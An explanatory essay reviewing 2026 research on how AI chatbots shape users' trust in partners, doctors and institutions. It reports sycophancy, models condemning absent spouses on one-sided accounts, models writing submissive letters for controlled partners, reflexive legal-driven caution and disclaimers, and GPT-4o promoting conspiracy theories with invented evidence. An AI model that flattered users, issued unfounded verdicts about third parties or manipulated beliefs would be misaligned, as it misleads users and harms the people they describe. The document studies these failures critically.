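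The labels "abusive," "narcissistic" and "toxic" need different evidence. "Abusive" describes conduct, and a user who has been hit can report that reliably. "Narcissistic" sounds like a clinical diagnosis, which nobody should make from a spouse's description. "Toxic" conveys little except disapproval.

Sharma and colleagues could not check whether the verdicts were wrong, because the model that rated the conversations had only the same one-sided accounts as the model that replied. Some of the spouses surely were abusive. The summaries show that Claude was far more confident than its evidence justified, but they are a poor guide to how often this happened, because the researchers found that summaries did not always match the conversations.

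In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but it stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Someone who wrongly concludes that her mother is a narcissist may be grateful for the conversation, and a company that trained its assistant on such ratings would reward it for helping her reach that conclusion.

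Companies usually train on ratings indirectly, through a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to elicit distortion from Claude, picking the replies this model scored highest did not make distortion much more or less common. Ordinary training may therefore leave the habit roughly unchanged.

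It is less clear that an agreeable assistant makes users think worse of the other person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) ran an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people to test whether this could explain why users in their three-week trial of sycophantic advice had become less satisfied with their social lives. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used a neutral one, and they were no less willing or able to take that person's perspective.

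This is reassuring about a single conversation, and it counts against one explanation of the trial's result. But the conversations in Claude's cluster on marriages ran from about 15 exchanges to more than 100. People who complain about someone may also already blame that person so much that another sympathetic listener makes no difference.

### Agreeing with whoever is typing

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is based on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. One common form of sycophancy was agreeing that the other person was at fault based only on the user's account.

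Pressure from users may be part of the reason. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Some criticised its first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on these patterns and used them to train later models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which older ones had already given in. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic can't say how much the scenarios contributed because other parts of the training had also changed. An assistant taught to hold its position may also dismiss objections it should consider, since a user who says "you don't know what he's like" may be about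 to explain something important.

Another test for one-sidedness is to tell an assistant both sides of a quarrel, in separate conversations. Klem and Peters did this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), using 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose disputes in which Reddit users had cleared the original poster. They gave the assistants the poster's account and a version from the other party's point of view, and asked only for a verdict on whoever was telling the story.

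Google's Gemini 3 Flash cleared both tellers in 21% of disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. If a husband and wife in one of these disputes had each consulted ChatGPT, there is a fair chance that it would have cleared them both.

Those figures are for the apps the public uses. Most researchers test models through the developer interface, where ChatGPT cleared both tellers in only 20% of disputes and DeepSeek in 82%. A company or regulator that relied on such tests could badly misjudge the answers ordinary users get.

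Two decent people can quarrel without either being at fault, so an assistant that clears both is not always contradicting itself. The assistants also weren't given the option of saying they couldn't tell. But assistants that had this option in another study did not use it much. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, described ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold, to three models in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open. The test was small, the models are now old, and one researcher coded all the replies.

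### How much a damning account should count

An assistant can't interview the other person, but it can consider how often it would hear the same story if the story were misleading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of the partners people complain about are controlling. Suppose also that users give a damning account of 90% of the controlling partners and 30% of the others, because people who are hurt or angry exaggerate and leave things out.

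Out of 1,000 partners, 100 are controlling, and 90 of those get a damning account. The other 900 are not controlling, but 270 of them get one too. The assistant therefore hears 360 damning accounts, of which 90 are about controlling partners:

P(controlling, given a damning account) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

The user's account raises the probability that the partner is controlling from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify asking questions but not to reach a verdict. Even though users almost always complain when a partner is controlling, an assistant that declared every such partner controlling would be wrong three times out of four.

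The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows for people who complain to assistants. If 25% of the partners were controlling, the same account would raise the probability to 50%. The right reply also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Mentioning a helpline to someone who doesn't need it wastes a few seconds, while persuading her to leave a good marriage does great harm.

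Specific facts can change the probability that a partner is controlling much more than strong language can. Suppose the assistant asks what happens when the user sees her friends, and she says her partner tracks her phone and punishes her for going out. If 60% of users with controlling partners would report this, and 4% of other users would, the probability rises from 25% to about 83%. Ten more messages about how selfish he is would barely change it, because people write those about both kinds of partner. An assistant should therefore sometimes revise its judgment after one new fact, but it should not be swayed by the volume of one-sided detail.

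The user may also be the controlling one. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) summarises research in which men who abuse their partners deny it, play it down or say that the victim provoked them. Some also present themselves as the victim, a tactic psychologists call DARVO ("deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender"). Claude used that term for users' spouses in one cluster, though it couldn't know which of the two was reversing the roles. A controlling husband could show his wife such a reply as proof from a neutral party that she is the abuser.

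### When the danger is real

Some users in Sharma and colleagues' sample were in serious danger and described domestic violence, including strangulation. An assistant that always defended existing relationships would help their abusers.

*Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested for this error in June and July 2026. The researchers wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She refused, he was upset, and she now asks for help with a letter that apologises, accepts all the blame and promises to share her location. The researchers sent versions of this message to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

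GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models wrote some form of it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek's model declined to write it in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. Of the letters these five models wrote, 67% came with a statement to her that the boyfriend's conduct was controlling, but he would see only the letter.

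The five models resisted him in 45% of replies when he claimed only to love her, and in 67% when he said he wanted to keep her safe. Saying that an ex had cheated on him did not make them more resistant, and the figure was again 45%. Similarly, in experiments by Harsey and Freyd, which Lyu and colleagues cite, people found the victim less believable and the perpetrator less abusive when the perpetrator posed as the injured party.

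Lyu and colleagues count refusing to write the letter as protection, but this is disputable because she may know that an apology is the safest way to get through the evening. They reply that a trained advocate would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. That seems right, though an advocate could also ask what she expects to happen if she sends nothing.

The woman's message is one-sided too, but in her boyfriend's favour. She says that he loves her and that she was wrong. But the actions she reports are evidence against him, and she has little reason to invent facts that undermine her own conclusion. An assistant should give such details more weight than the same details from someone building a case against a partner.

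### Naming the danger and finding other people

Lyu and colleagues describe coercive control as a lasting pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that leaves a partner with much less freedom to act. They draw on Evan Stark, whose work shifted attention from the number of assaults to victims' loss of liberty. On this definition, the signs to look for are a partner who monitors the user's phone or movements, cuts her off from friends and family, makes rules for her daily life, or reacts so badly to a refusal that she is afraid to refuse again. One jealous remark does not establish such a pattern, but even a single threat or assault justifies a warning.

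An assistant can give that warning without pretending to know the partner. It can say, "Tracking your phone and punishing you for seeing friends is controlling," which is true of the conduct she has described, whatever he would say. She can correct the description if it is wrong, whereas "He's a narcissist" gives her nothing to check. According to Lyu and colleagues, the World Health Organization's handbook for health workers takes a similar approach. It lists controlling behaviour as a form of partner violence, and tells workers to assure a woman that she is not to blame and to let her wishes determine her care.

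The research here is about partners, but by analogy the same signs probably apply to others, such as a father who reads his adult daughter's messages or a religious group that forbids its members to phone their relatives.

Naming such a danger doesn't reduce any warranted trust, and it may help restore some, because isolating a victim also undermines her trust in everyone else. If her partner has spent two years telling her that her sister is a bad influence, an assistant that helps her call her sister is restoring trust she had good reason to have. But if the assistant becomes her only confidant, she is as isolated as before.

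"Talk to someone you trust" can be bad advice for a woman whose partner abuses her, because the person she trusts may report back to him. Australian services for migrant and refugee women told researchers that some perpetrators act as their partners' interpreters, and so control what doctors and the police hear. So an assistant should ask her whether she knows someone her partner has no hold over, such as an old friend he has never met, and also suggest a specialist service.

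The assistant should not try to replace that service. Lyu and colleagues cite a review in which experts assessed four models' answers about abuse through phones and online accounts. The experts rated most of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. The assistant should ask early on whether the man can read what is on her phone, because if he tracks her location, he may be reading the conversation too.

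## Doctors and other experts when chatbots give advice

An assistant knows much less than a user does about her husband, but it may know more than she does about her rash, and sometimes more than her doctor does. This makes trust in experts a different problem from trust in friends, because an assistant that protects a patient's trust in her doctor might keep her from the correct diagnosis.

### Before the doctor or instead of one

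In early 2026, 32% of American adults said they had asked an AI chatbot about their health in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional, according to a poll of 1,343 people by the health research group KFF (2026). Use of chatbots for health questions seems to be growing quickly. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that one in six American adults asked a chatbot about health at least once a month. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a more recent survey that put the share at 29%.

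Most people who ask chatbots about their health seem to see doctors too. Of those who asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a professional, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. The rest had not necessarily replaced their doctors, since many may have asked about something minor. PBS concluded from recent polls that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care. That is probably true of most people, but polls can't measure how many visits would have happened without chatbots. In July 2026, a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result.

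Distrust of doctors doesn't seem to be the main motive for asking chatbots about health. KFF found that 65% of users gave speed as a major reason, while only 18% cited AI being as reliable as a professional. About as many couldn't afford to see anyone (19%), or had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment (18%, but 38% of users under 30). Users without a doctor have hardly any existing relationship of trust that an assistant could weaken.

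Even so, 47% of Americans in a Pew survey published in October 2026 said they expected AI to harm relationships between doctors and patients. To find out whether they are right, researchers have to give a chatbot to some patients and not to others.

### A trial in a Chinese hospital

Chen and colleagues ran a trial covering 11,666 visits at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. A random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors received a link to a medical chatbot, on average a day before the appointment. Patients with the link were about as likely as the others to turn up, buy the medicines their doctor prescribed and complete their tests.

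In a survey after the visit, however, 84.5% of patients with the link intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Patients with the link were also slightly less satisfied. The survey had no question about trust. Intending to follow a doctor's advice is a fairly close measure because it concerns reliance, but a patient who trusts her doctor may still not intend to follow the advice because she hates taking pills.

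The 5.5-point drop is also suspiciously large, because only 17% of patients with the link used the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only its users, and they answered the survey at the same rate as everyone else, the users' intention to comply must have fallen by about 32 points (5.5 divided by 0.17). That is hard to believe, since they went on to buy their medicines as usual. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the link answered less often, so the respondents may have been an unusual group.

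Doctors also reported lower compliance, though these estimates are rough because they come from 171 doctors. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot were more likely to say that communication went very smoothly, but the patients found it less smooth. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese study that suggests one reason. When people posing as patients showed some knowledge of antibiotics, doctors prescribed fewer of them but were also less courteous.

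It is unclear whether the patients lost any trust that was warranted. The chatbot added a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and they earn money from the drugs they sell, so some patients were probably right to become more sceptical. But Chen and colleagues trace the chatbot's caution partly to developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer may be blamed for a drug's side effects but doesn't have to pay for an unnecessary scan. Patients who shifted some trust from the hospital to the chatbot were therefore relying on a product whose developer also had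 interests of its own.

The researchers followed the patients' medical records until December 2025. Those who had received the link were still slightly more likely to have tests, while the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The researchers did not survey the patients again, and no study seems to have followed patients' trust in their doctors over time.

### When the chatbot and the doctor disagree

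In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured trust in a doctor played by a chatbot. In an online stress-management session, "Dr. Alex" recommended cognitive behavioural therapy to 135 American adults and offered to get a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain and so trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like, according to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*.

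Feeling more uncertain may be the correct response. If two competent sources disagree, at least one is wrong, and the patient usually can't tell which. The doubt is a mistake only if it all falls on the doctor, and with real patients it doesn't always. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a small interview study, conflicting answers lowered patients' trust in the chatbot. These patients had a great deal at stake and had met their doctors, whereas Dr. Alex was a stranger.

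Chatbots may also strengthen trust in doctors. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about their symptoms. Most said it had reinforced their trust in doctors or left it intact. Consultations were short, and the AI could explain afterwards why the doctor had chosen a drug or test, which made some patients less suspicious of overprescribing.

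One woman had the opposite experience. AI suggested that her radiating pain could be shingles, but a doctor who saw no rash recommended a breast examination. The examination found nothing wrong, and a second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. She trusted the first doctor less as a result. She may have been too harsh, because checking for something more serious can be good medicine even when it turns up nothing.

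Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people and found that those who rated the AI's explanations more highly trusted doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). This is weak evidence that AI builds trust, since some people give high ratings to everything. The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it probably missed those who had stopped going because they had lost trust.

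Agreement between a chatbot and a doctor deserves less weight than patients seem to give it. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a test in which an AI system gave its opinion either before or after a clinician. The AI had been told to reason independently, but when it went second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A patient who types "my doctor thinks it's a virus, is that right?" may therefore get an answer that mostly repeats the doctor's opinion. She would learn more by describing her symptoms first and mentioning the diagnosis later.

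### Distrust that comes first

People may also turn to AI because they already distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this deferred trust. They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, but AI was the most common choice for factual questions. In the three situations the researchers analysed most closely, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

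The evidence for this is thin. None of the advisers was a doctor, and most students were women of about 19. The statistical models also predicted badly. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, they would correctly identify the one who chose AI 54-63% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's abstract reports a higher score of up to 0.86, but on that measure even random guesses score well when most students choose AI. Students also rated adults as more trustworthy than AI overall.

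The idea is still plausible, and if it is true, comparing chatbot users with other people could be badly misleading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 out of 1,000 patients distrust their doctors, and that half of these 300 use a chatbot, as do a quarter of the other 700. Then 150 of the 325 chatbot users distrust their doctors (46%), compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22%). A survey would show that chatbot users are about twice as likely to distrust doctors, even though no chatbot has changed anyone's mind.

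Both processes could also happen at once. A patient whose doctor dismissed her pain might turn to a chatbot, get a sympathetic answer and become less willing to try another doctor. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas warn of this kind of loss of trust, but they measured trust only once, so they couldn't observe it. Researchers could test for it by asking people how much they trust their doctors before they first use a chatbot for health, and again a year later.

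If a patient distrusted their doctor before turning to a chatbot, an assistant that tries to repair that trust may be disputing what the patient experienced. It would do better to ask what the doctor did. Someone whose doctor ignored a symptom for months may need a different doctor, while someone who resents a nine-minute appointment, the average in the Sichuan hospital, may only need help using the time well.

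### Would protecting trust in doctors protect their mistakes?

To be warranted, trust in a person has to match that person's competence. If an AI system is more reliable than a doctor on some question, a patient who always believes the doctor will be wrong more often than if she believed the AI, and an assistant that encourages her to always believe the doctor is reinforcing misplaced trust.

Suppose an AI system correctly judges whether a mole is cancerous 90% of the time and a family doctor 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about four times out of five, and an assistant that always deferred to the doctor would usually recommend the wrong answer.

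Regulators have begun to trust AI with some medical decisions. A 2026 pilot in Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions for common medications. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so Utah is in effect trusting the AI only to decide whether to renew it. Some patients may soon have less reason to see a doctor, though the pilot's approval doesn't establish that the AI is better than a doctor at noticing when a drug should be changed.

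Doctors can do poorly at tasks that suit AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions, many of them hard to recognise. The doctors' first guess was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points. But the researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right in roughly 79% of cases, so the result shows how much doctors gain from a reliable system, not how reliable AI is. The doctors also had only a photograph, whereas in a clinic they could have touched the skin and asked when the rash began.

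The first reply to the argument from accuracy is that the doctor may have information the AI lacks. If an examination raised the doctor's accuracy on the mole from 70% to 95%, the AI would be right in only about a third of their disagreements. According to a 2026 study covered by SciTechDaily, people also describe their symptoms less well to chatbots than to physicians, so a system that does well on complete written cases may do worse with real patients. A doctor who has treated a patient before may know that the patient never complains, though patients in Sichuan rarely saw the same specialist twice.

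Patients also need to know when to believe the AI. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They scored 70% alone and 76% with an AI that was right 83% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. When a language model explained the AI's answer, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. Without an explanation, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Explanations therefore made people follow the AI more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes. On these figures, explained advice helps overall if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. But that calculation treats all errors as equal, and missing a melanoma is far worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

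An older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also found that people rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but these experiments suggest that many of them would call a wrong answer helpful too.

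Accountability is another reason to value a doctor, even if she is no more accurate than the AI. She can lose her licence for prescribing carelessly, so she has a motive to be careful and patients have somewhere to complain. Patients can sue an AI company, as the Florida man has done, but fear of such lawsuits also seems to have helped skew the Sichuan chatbot's advice. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people can be right to distrust even a reliable system if whoever runs it has conflicting interests. Their example is an insurer that uses an accurate health-risk score to raise premiums. By the same reasoning, patients can be right to distrust a hospital that profits from its prescriptions.

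The last reply is that future patients may suffer if AI takes over routine cases, because fewer doctors may get the experience they need to catch its errors. When Xu's team gave the doctors' task to medical students, the students were more likely than experienced doctors to go along with the AI's mistakes, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Losing that experience would be a real harm, much like the loss of social capital when neighbours stop looking out for each other. But it is a poor reason to send any particular patient to a clinic, because the patient came for help with her skin, and medical schools and health services can pay for training directly.

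Similar questions arise with lawyers, whose clients also struggle to judge the advice they pay for. Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy, who found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil courts. This may help people who could never have afforded a lawyer, but those who would otherwise have hired one lose an adviser with a duty to them.

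### Three ways to mention a doctor

Suppose a woman has had a blocked nose and mild facial pain for six days. Her doctor has prescribed an antibiotic, but she has read that most sinus infections clear up without one, and she asks an AI assistant whether to take it. The assistant could bring up her doctor in three ways.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Reflex disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor. Please consult a healthcare professional." |
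| Referral that says what the doctor can add | "Your doctor examined you, and I can't. Ring and ask what made an antibiotic seem necessary, and whether it would be safe to wait a few days." |
| Explanation of the disagreement | "Most sinus infections are viral, so doctors often wait if symptoms are mild and have lasted less than ten days. They may prescribe sooner if someone is very ill or has a weak immune system. Does either apply to you?" |

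The disclaimer mainly protects the company. It is useless to her, because she has just consulted a healthcare professional. It would be the same whether her doctor was excellent or careless, so it can't help her decide how much to trust that doctor.

The referral respects warranted trust because it gives her a reason to go back to the doctor, who may have seen something she doesn't know about. It also lets her find out if the doctor hadn't. A good referral depends on the doctor having something to add. If she had only asked what "viral" means, sending her back to the surgery would waste her time and the doctor's. If she reported swelling around one eye, the assistant should tell her to get urgent care and leave the details for later.

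Explaining the disagreement best supports warranted trust here, because her trust in the doctor can then rise or fall for a good reason. The prescription makes sense if she is having chemotherapy, but if she is otherwise healthy, she has a fair question for the doctor. A chatbot that warns about antibiotics almost every time, as the one in Sichuan did, would nudge her away from the prescription whatever the doctor had found.

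Explanations can also mislead. Fluent reasons made Xu's participants follow wrong answers more often. The assistant should therefore give her something the doctor can confirm or correct, and should not on its own authority tell her to stop the antibiotic. Xu suggested that patients come to appointments ready to discuss what they have noticed, what they have learned, what remains uncertain and their questions. Sundar, one of the researchers behind the Dr. Alex experiment, advised doctors to explain why an AI system might disagree with them, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients.

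None of this helps much if she can't afford to go back. About a fifth of AI health users are in that position, and for them "ask your doctor" is little better than the disclaimer. The assistant could suggest a pharmacist or a free clinic, say what each could check, and tell her which symptoms would justify paying for a doctor.

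## Chatbots, conspiracy beliefs and trust in institutions

A patient can ask her doctor why he prescribed an antibiotic, but hardly anyone can question the head of a statistics agency or the detectives in a murder case. People's trust in institutions therefore depends heavily on what they hear from others, and they now hear some of it from chatbots.

### Do people trust chatbots more than officials?

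The best-known figure comes from the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* by the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say over AI. The index states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But this figure seems to come from two separate questions. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted a chatbot but not officials could therefore be from 30% to 58%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. When asked to compare the two directly, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

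The 58% comes from online sessions with 1,052 people in 68 countries, or about 15 per country, who were probably more comfortable with technology than most. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds of the survey, puts trust in chatbots at 50%. The question also favours chatbots, because a chatbot only has to help the person typing, while a representative has to weigh one voter's interests against everyone else's and may rightly vote for a tax that leaves that voter worse off.

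In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, more people also trusted chatbots (55%) than the companies that make them (34%). But the wording differed here too, since the survey asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests and whether companies would "do what is right".

American figures are lower. In December 2025, the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* surveyed a representative sample of adults and found that 34% had high or very high confidence in AI tools, about the same as for the media and business. People who trusted AI tools also tended to trust corporations, social media platforms, the government and the Republican Party. Trust in universities, the press and the Democratic Party formed a second cluster. The researchers concluded that people who trust the institutions in one cluster probably distrust those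 in the other, but separate clusters could also mean that trust in one is unrelated to trust in the other.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found trust in news at its lowest since measurement began in 2015. The share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Among these users, 44% trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The 44% covers only people who have chosen to get news this way, so it is weak evidence of how much the wider public trusts AI-generated news.

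Polls by companies that sell survey data are weaker evidence, because a striking headline helps to sell the product. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin (2026) calls AI one of the most distrusted industries that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. This may be consistent with the 58%, because someone can distrust the AI industry and still trust the chatbot that helped with their tax return. As with doctors, people may have distrusted officials before they used chatbots, so none of these surveys can show whether chatbots reduce trust in officials.

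### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide better evidence about cause and effect. They are relevant to institutional trust because such theories are often about secret plots by a government, a company or a health agency.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and an AI model condensed this into a statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their evidence, while others discussed something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the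 AI's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet emotional or social needs, so evidence would barely affect them. Besides giving evidence, the AI was patient and polite, seemed neutral and wrote at length, any of which might have persuaded people. To find out what mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American believers, changing one feature at a time. Participants' belief started at about 81 out of 100.

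| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| First | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
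| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Across the conversations, belief also fell further when the AI's first message contained more evidence and cited more sources. Building rapport made no detectable difference.

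The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the effect of the standard conversation, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. The version without evidence lacked several things, including specific facts, citations and logical argument, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Most participants kept their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard conversation.

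### Why people who trusted AI moved further

Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust added about 2.1 points to the AI's effect on belief. The beliefs of people with fairly low trust in AI still moved by nearly 11 points.

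Trust in AI may have mattered because participants couldn't check most of the evidence themselves. If an AI writes that the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C, a reader who thinks AI is usually accurate has more reason to accept the claim. However, the researchers did not randomly assign trust in AI, so people who trust it may have changed their beliefs more for another reason, such as being more open to new information in general.

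Experiments that change only who people think they are talking to suggest that AI has no special authority. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a study of COVID-19 theories, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points among these participants and by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to AI. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have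 exaggerated the difference, though those people had started with similar beliefs.

### Does trust in the accused institution recover?

Someone who stops believing that the government staged an event may still think it lies about everything else. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with 472 people who held conspiracy beliefs about it. They ran another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. Participants talked to an AI about the event, read 15 facts about it, or discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. They also rated how much they trusted the official explanation.

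In both experiments, participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more after the conversation about the event than after the one about pets. Trust in the official explanation did not clearly change in the Trump experiment. In the Kirk experiment, it rose by 5 points out of 100 compared with the pet group, but not clearly more than in the group given the list of facts.

The researchers suggest that trust didn't rise after the Trump shooting because there was hardly any official explanation to trust, except that security had failed. This shows a problem with using conspiracy beliefs to measure trust in institutions. A person who accepts that a gunman got through because of bad security may stop suspecting the Secret Service of a plot but start doubting its competence. This lower level of trust may be more justified than the person's earlier one.

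Two months after the Trump experiment, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Compared with other participants, those who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would know the truth about the second. This looks like a more lasting change in how they saw people in power, but the sample was 270 people. A larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting. None of these experiments seems to have established whether people came to trust the FBI, the police or the government more in general.

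In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered. An assistant that vouches for the authorities just after a crisis may therefore have less information about it than the user does.

### Trusting the AI's account instead

A user who accepts an institution's version of events because an AI repeats it may trust only the AI. The way to tell is to see whether the user still accepts that version when the AI argues for the opposite.

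*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. That confidence rose to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

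This person probably trusted the AI throughout and changed their opinion of the government to match what it said. Their trust in the government is unlikely to have collapsed and recovered within one sitting. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, people's trust in AI rose more when the model promoted the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. They rated the model about equally unbiased in both cases.

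The company's choices about its AI therefore matter. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as effective at debunking them. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. But even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories it promoted by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Most of its specific claims were true, so an assistant can apparently mislead people about an institution largely by choosing which true things to mention.

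### How much influence is at stake

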